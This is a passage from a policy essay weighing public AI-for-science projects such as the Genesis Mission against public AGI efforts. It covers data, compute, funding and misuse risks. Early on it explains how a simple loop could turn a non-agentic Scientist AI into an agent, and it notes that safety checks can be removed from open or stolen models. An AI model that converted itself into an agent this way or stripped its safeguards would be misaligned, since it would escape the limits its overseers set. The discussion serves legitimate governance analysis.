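One objection to both proposals is that people can easily turn a tool into an agent. Aguirre, like Bengio and colleagues, concedes much of this. He writes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A simple program would supply the goal and the ability to act, and rely on the Scientist AI for intelligence. It would ask what an agent would do next to reach the goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again.

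As a technical safeguard, Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy of the Scientist AI check the questions and answers for danger. This works only while the operator wants the check. *Keep The Future Human* points out that users can generally remove the safety measures from an openly released model, and a thief could do the same with a stolen one. Bengio and colleagues accept that laws and treaties would also be necessary. There may also be pressure from inside the project to make the system more agentic. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists "agentic extensions" among the group's current research, although the safety case does not cover them.

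The objection is much weaker for a narrow model. Nobody can get a plan out of a protein predictor by asking it repeatedly, because it only ever returns protein structures. Aguirre's three properties show how much systems that all count as AI for science can differ:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Low | Low | Superhuman at one task |
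| Power-grid model | Low as an adviser, higher if it controls equipment | Low | High within its field |
| Laboratory agent running on a commercial general-purpose model | High | High | High, though uneven |

The protein predictor AlphaFold also took little computation to train, about a hundred-thousandth of what went into GPT-4, according to Aguirre. That is thousands of times less than the limit in the MAGIC proposal, so even a strict cap would allow it. Some scientific models are much larger. Training the DNA model Evo2 took 2,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and would have cost about $10 million.

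A grid model could do serious damage if it controlled equipment and made a mistake, but it could not pursue aims outside the grid. The White House wants Genesis researchers to improve grid planning and operation, so they will have to decide how much control to give the model.

The laboratory agent is close to the combination that Aguirre wants to prohibit. Its operators could limit it to a few instruments and cut off its internet access. Bengio and colleagues think a narrow agent with restricted actions, such as one that runs a drug-discovery robot, might be safe enough to use. But a general-purpose model still contains knowledge well beyond its task, so the restrictions have to hold for as long as the agent runs.

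Public programmes are already moving in this direction. One of the Genesis challenges is to build autonomous laboratories for "self-driving experimentation at unprecedented scale". *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British public research funder ARIA, describes early trials in which AI systems propose experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to choose the next ones.

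### If companies build AGI anyway

A public science project would not stop companies from building AGI, so without other measures it would leave most of the risk from AGI in place. To prevent that, Aguirre would rely mainly on hard caps on the computation that developers use to train and run AI. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties, and give those who build more limited systems some protection from liability. By May 2026 he was also calling for access limits, external guardrails and international cooperation, according to Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements with Anthony Aguirre*.

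Aguirre also thinks an American Manhattan Project would do little to speed up AGI, because companies are already investing about as heavily as they can. He worries more that it would inspire a Chinese project and make agreements harder to reach. If he is right, the choice between the two public projects affects how other countries react more than when AGI arrives.

Someone who expects companies to reach AGI soon could instead conclude that a public AGI project is safer. A government that had spent its money on protein and fusion models might have little control over the most important AI systems. A public AGI project could bring AGI development under better security and democratic supervision, as Haydn Belfield hopes his public-private partnership would. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the project absorbing or restraining the private efforts rather than becoming another competitor.

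Science projects might improve safety indirectly. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get the benefits of AI from something safer than an agent. Agreement is harder because general-purpose models already provide some of those benefits, and people would have to give up systems they use.

### Does science funding speed up general-purpose AI?

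A science project could also make AGI arrive sooner, even if nobody involved intends it. The research organisation Forethought has examined international AI projects in terms of differential AI development, which means advancing safer and more beneficial kinds of AI faster than dangerous ones. A science project contributes to differential development only if it helps science more than it helps the race to AGI.

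New methods from a science project could also benefit other kinds of AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects scientists to invent model designs that could give non-scientific AI new functions or make it more energy-efficient. IFP counts this as a benefit, though people worried about AGI would not. It also wants governments to train scientists to build AI models and to place machine learning engineers in laboratories, and some of these people may later join AI companies. So far, though, much of the borrowing has been by science. Many scientific models, including the latest AlphaFold, use the transformer, the design behind large language models. The EU's planned "moonshot" on next-generation AI is more of a concern for the spread of methods to AGI than another protein model would be.

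Data is harder to contain, because developers could add scientific datasets to the training data of general-purpose models or use them to adapt existing ones. IFP recommends paying for large scientific datasets partly because they will be useful whichever kind of AI wins. It also suggests prize competitions with precise scores, and robotic laboratories whose results could train models by trial and error. Aguirre observes that an AI system can usually learn to reach a goal once people define success clearly, so a public collection of scored research problems would also help AI companies train their models. Restricting access would limit these uses, but would also keep out many of the scientists the data is meant to help.

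For chips, the effect on general-purpose AI is intended. One of the July 2026 Genesis challenges is for the Energy Department to help develop very efficient microelectronics "for both AI computing and national security". Chips that make fusion simulations cheaper could also make chatbots cheaper to train. New designs can take years to reach factories, so the research is unlikely to affect the next few models. A government that pays for chip research could ask for the built-in controls that Aguirre wants, but the White House didn't mention any in its announcement.

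Research agents could have the largest effect, because AI development is a science. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes a research project from idea to finished manuscript without human help. In 2025, one of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. An agent that can propose a material, test it and learn from the result needs many of the same skills as one that improves AI models.

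One workshop paper doesn't show that agents can already invent important new training methods, and neither does Manso's test of GPT-5.5. His questions had right answers, so they didn't test the ability to decide what is worth trying, which inventing a method requires. Building a good autonomous laboratory requires improving that judgement, so this form of spillover would grow with the project's success.

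How much these effects matter depends on what companies would have done without the public money. They already spend heavily on research agents and chips, so public programmes probably add little to either. Public money adds more where companies have underinvested, such as in expensive experimental data. Science also gains most in these areas, so the overall balance still favours a science project over one that aims directly at AGI. The advantage shrinks if the money goes mainly to general research agents.

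### Biology and weapons

Aguirre's three properties help to assess whether people might lose control of an AI system, but they are a poor guide to whether people might misuse it. A narrow model with no autonomy could still help someone design a harmful virus or material. Keep The Future Human notes this risk and recommends strict limits on releasing dangerous tools to the public. A science project therefore does not automatically carry less risk of misuse than an AGI project.

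Genesis includes some military work by design. According to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, seven of the Energy Department's 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. Several are defensive, such as tracing radioactive material to its source and looking for signs of smuggling. Others would help maintain and modernise American warheads faster. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, says nobody is proposing to let AI launch a nuclear attack. He worries more that officials will treat AI as an "oracle" when they judge whether an attack is under way.

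The biological work is mostly civilian. Three of the challenges the White House announced in July deal with biology beyond ordinary medical research. One would combine AI models with autonomous laboratories to predict, from genes and proteins, how whole living systems behave. Another would help companies use microbes to make fuels, chemicals and materials on a commercial scale. The third would have health, security and farming agencies use AI to detect biological threats early, identify their source and develop countermeasures faster.

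The announcement lists no safeguards against misuse of these models, but Trump's original order required cybersecurity and user vetting across the platform, and individual agencies may have their own rules. IFP suggests that developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, check who is using them, and give wider access only to trusted researchers. It also suggests screening the models' answers and preparing for incidents. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who used to work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told Scientific American that some of the Genesis money should go to countermeasures and cybersecurity.

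There is some evidence that AI did not make beginners much more dangerous in 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. IFP notes that language models can give expert-level advice on laboratory problems in virology, but the trial suggests that such advice does not easily make up for a lack of practical skill.

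But a trial of this size could have missed a modest effect, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues tested novices, so their result does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist. They also did not study the kind of system Genesis is funding, which connects specialised biological models to laboratories that run their own experiments. A robotic laboratory could supply some of the practical skill that the novices lacked.

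## Which kind of project would serve the public better?

Even a safe project wastes public money if companies would have done the same work anyway. Companies already spend enormous sums building general-purpose models, and several have also started science programmes.

### Data that no company would pay for

Markets tend to underfund basic research. A company that works out the structure of a protein can't charge everyone who later uses that knowledge, including its competitors, so the work may lose the company money even if it is worth far more to society than it costs. Early research is also slow and risky. In Renaissance Philanthropy's *Rethinking AI for Science Funding*, Dorothy Chou and Zoë Brammer of Google DeepMind estimate that science start-ups often need $5 million to $10 million just to reach a proof of concept, and think venture capital can't carry that risk alone.

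The Protein Data Bank, an open archive of protein structures that began at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1971, is the usual example of what public money can do. To add one structure, a team typically grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and uses the scattered rays to work out where the atoms are. The archive's American curators put the average cost at about $100,000 per structure. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on roughly 170,000 of these structures, so the experiments behind its training data cost something like $17 billion, much of it from governments and charities. That data let DeepMind predict the shapes of nearly every known protein.

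Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, cited AlphaFold when asked on a podcast what success would look like, according to Potomac Officers Club. But the government paid for data for AlphaFold, and a company built the model. AlphaFold is therefore a good argument for public datasets and a weaker one for public AI models.

A reader of Chou and Brammer's essay objected that the public built the Protein Data Bank while the economic gains went to Google. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and gave away its predictions, but it allows only non-commercial use of the trained AlphaFold 3 model. Chou and Brammer want governments to build similar archives for genomics, materials and climate, with licences that let companies use them freely, which would benefit their employer among others. Still, a restrictive licence on the Protein Data Bank might have prevented AlphaFold.

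The US government has other data that no company could easily assemble. For instance, the White House plans to combine veterans' health records with genetic data from the Million Veteran Program to train models that detect disease earlier. But CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, an early assessment by a Washington think tank, warns that agencies struggle to share even basic datasets because of legal limits, security rules and incompatible systems. The Energy Department's laboratories run on different networks, and university researchers who do experiments there often take the data home. CSIS also expects the department to have trouble hiring AI specialists on government salaries.

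### Too many goals?

Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. The Institute for Progress says the Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis has 26, most of them drawn from work already under way at the national laboratories. It also thinks the Department of Energy is trying to do two different jobs. One is to solve specific problems, such as cleaning up nuclear waste, which needs the data and staff of a particular laboratory. The other is to build a general platform for scientists, which needs common systems across all 17 laboratories. The think tank wants officials to decide which job comes first.

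The comparison with the Manhattan Project is a little unfair. Officials in 1942 knew what they wanted to build, while nobody knows which field of science AI will help most, so it makes sense to fund several. But most of the first Genesis awards would pay for only a demonstration and are far too small to fund another Protein Data Bank.

A more damaging criticism is that companies already lead in much of what Genesis plans to build. They have produced most of the leading scientific AI models. The national laboratories pioneered autonomous laboratories for materials science, but start-ups such as Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Radical AI have since raised large sums to develop them. The Institute for Progress wants the department to focus on basic science, classified research, datasets from its particle accelerators and other large instruments, and problems that need national coordination,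 such as the electricity grid. It would support a new model only if the model added something, for example by being open to everyone.

Narrowing the list would be politically difficult, because some laboratories would lose out and their senators might then oppose the whole programme. The think tank also warns against putting all the department's money into Genesis, since small, early grants contributed to both AlphaFold and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. If Genesis displaced such grants, which Gil denies, it could do more harm than good.

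### What companies give and get

The leading AI companies now have their own science programmes, built around general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes OpenAI for Science as an effort to combine the company's models with the tools and workflows of real laboratories. OpenAI has installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos shared by researchers at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Anthropic has offered the Department of Energy its Claude models and a team of engineers to build agents for the national laboratories, according to EnergyNow (2025).

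The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists both companies. The agreements are memorandums of understanding, which set out intentions more than obligations. OpenAI's provides for exchanging information and leaves projects to later contracts. The terms probably vary, since the head of Radical AI told FedScoop that his company "went back and forth" with the department to customise its agreement.

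Companies can also join the Genesis Mission Consortium, whose members contribute computing power, model access or expertise and receive access to the Department of Energy's data, expertise and facilities. In July, the department counted more than $800 million in commitments (Department of Energy, 2026). In October, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million.

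These sums are hard to compare with cash. If a company values its credits at list price, they cost it less than their face value. A laboratory that builds its methods around one company's products may also have to start paying when the credits run out, although the department has promised that anything made for Genesis will be "architecture-agnostic", which should make switching easier. Companies also get expert testing of a kind they would otherwise have to buy. At an event across nine national laboratories, more than 1,000 scientists tested AI models on problems from their own fields and gave feedback to inform future systems.

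OpenAI did not say in its announcement who keeps the data from its work with the laboratories. The rules for projects that Genesis funds are clearer, because the Department of Energy published templates in July 2026 (*Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612*). Award winners may own the resulting inventions. The government gets a free and irrevocable licence to use them, including for developing AI models in its planned science cloud. It can also make the owner license an invention to others in some cases, such as when the owner isn't trying to put it to practical use. Federal agencies have had such "march-in rights" since 1980, but none had exercised them by the end of 2024.

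There are two templates for data. Under the open template, the government can use and publish everything the project delivers. Under the proprietary template, the award winner can keep curated data and model data confidential for a number of years that the department sets in each contract. The government's rights cover only what the project delivers, so those rights depend heavily on how officials write the list of deliverables.

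The template the projects choose will largely determine whether the public gains or merely subsidises vendors. The Protein Data Bank was so valuable because anyone could download it. If most Genesis projects choose the proprietary terms, the data from each of those will help one company first and everyone else years later. Companies lead few of the first projects, but Wilkinson reports that more companies took part in them than universities, laboratories or non-profits.

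### Publicly funded general-purpose models

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want governments to fund general-purpose models, though not to race for AGI. They call for "public AI", meaning models and infrastructure that are supported by public money, available to everyone, and maintained by accountable institutions. Several of them work for organisations that build or promote such models.

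Tan and colleagues want public institutions to pay for running and improving models as well as training them. They argue that although anyone can download an open model, running a large one and adapting it to a task takes expensive hardware and skilled staff. Most of the strongest open models also come from companies, which can stop releasing them. Meta has reportedly decided that Llama 4 will be the last of its open Llama models, and in April 2026 Alibaba withdrew the free version of its Qwen Code programming tool.

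One way to organise this is an "Airbus for AI". European governments created Airbus by pooling national aircraft makers that were each too small to compete with Boeing. In the AI version, several countries would each set up a body organised like a public utility, and these bodies would work together on models.

Switzerland has already built a public model on its own. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in more than 1,000 languages. Its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a third of what GPT-4 took in 2022, but six times the limit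 in the MAGIC proposal, so that safety cap would have banned even a model of this modest size. A non-profit, the Public AI Inference Utility, uses donated computing power to offer Apertus for free.

The first objection to public models is cost, though a modest model is cheap by government standards. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, has access to more than 10 million hours of processor time on four public supercomputers, which would be worth $20 million to $30 million at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. But Tan and colleagues call the quality of its models so far "unremarkable" compared with open families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Matching those would cost much more, and matching the best closed models would cost even more.

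Critics also expect a public project to be slow and wasteful. Tan and colleagues respond by citing GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. Hubble is an odd example, because it launched years late with a misshapen mirror that astronauts had to correct for. It was still worth having because no other telescope could do the same work, but a language model released two years late has to compete with better ones that people can download for free.

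LAION's record is better evidence. The German non-profit trained models, partly on public supercomputers, that link text with images and sound. Some matched or beat similar models from closed laboratories when they came out. Its audio model had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026, compared with 6 million for a popular version of Llama. A small public effort can do well in an area that companies neglect, and might also do well with languages they neglect. Sweden built GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT was poor at Scandinavian languages.

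The third worry is that companies will capture the project. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta and others would profit if governments paid to run open models. They cite CERN and the European Research Council as institutions that have resisted capture. But neither has to buy its most important equipment from a firm as dominant as Nvidia, whose chips trained Apertus. A public model can reduce dependence on chatbot companies without reducing dependence on Nvidia.

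For these reasons, the best arguments for public models are that they can be open, support neglected languages and come with a guarantee that nobody will withdraw them. None of these benefits requires the most capable model in the world, and none is a reason to build AGI.

### Letting researchers choose

Governments could also buy computing power and let researchers decide how to use it. A protein biologist, a safety researcher and a team training a Welsh language model could all use the same machine, and officials would not have to guess which work matters most.

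The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot lets American researchers and teachers apply for free access to federal supercomputers, commercial cloud services, models and datasets. A federal task force had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot relied heavily on donations instead, including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft, mostly as services.

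Britain bought its own machines for its AI Research Resource (AIRR). The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia superchips. It cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. Researchers apply for time on it and pay nothing. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, training one model the size of Apertus would take the entire machine about five weeks. It can therefore support many small projects or an occasional large one. In its *Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government promised to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030.

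The European Union's planned "gigafactories" would be much larger. The European Commission originally described sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, the number LAION's petition had asked for. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen said Europe plans seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. Private investors are supposed to provide most of the money, and they will want paying customers, so researchers may get only part of the capacity.

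Shared computing also has limits. It doesn't produce new experimental data, and an allocation committee still decides whose project gets a large share. It doesn't resolve the safety question either, because a researcher could use public chips to make general-purpose AI more capable as easily as to study its dangers.

### How small the public sums are

In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* listed the year's capital spending plans for the four largest American investors: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, and the $5 billion in federal commitments to Genesis is about 0.7 percent of that.

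No plausible correction would close the gap between the two figures, although they measure different things. The companies' plans cover one calendar year, whereas the White House gave no period for its $5 billion. The companies are also buying buildings and equipment, much of it to serve paying customers and some of it unrelated to AI, while Genesis money goes largely to research.

Suresh Garimella, who chairs the department's Genesis subcommittee, asks for at least $3 billion a year starting in 2028 in the Washington Examiner's *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (2026). Garimella, who is also president of the University of Arizona, wants some of the money to go to universities. Three billion dollars is only 0.4 percent of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

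A public AGI project on this scale could not compete with the companies. One on the scale of the Manhattan Project, at about $100 billion a year in today's terms, would spend roughly a seventh as much as they do. That could pay for a leading laboratory, particularly since the project would have no customers to serve. But it would need the same chips, power and engineers as the companies, so some of the money would only bid up prices. Governments would probably hire the companies to do the work, as Michael Kuiken expected. The public would get more control over AGI, through ownership and stricter security, but perhaps no more AI than it would have had anyway.

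The size of the gap matters less for a science project if the money is spent on experimental data. At $100,000 per protein structure, $5 billion would pay for 50,000 new ones, nearly 30 percent of the number used to train AlphaFold 2.
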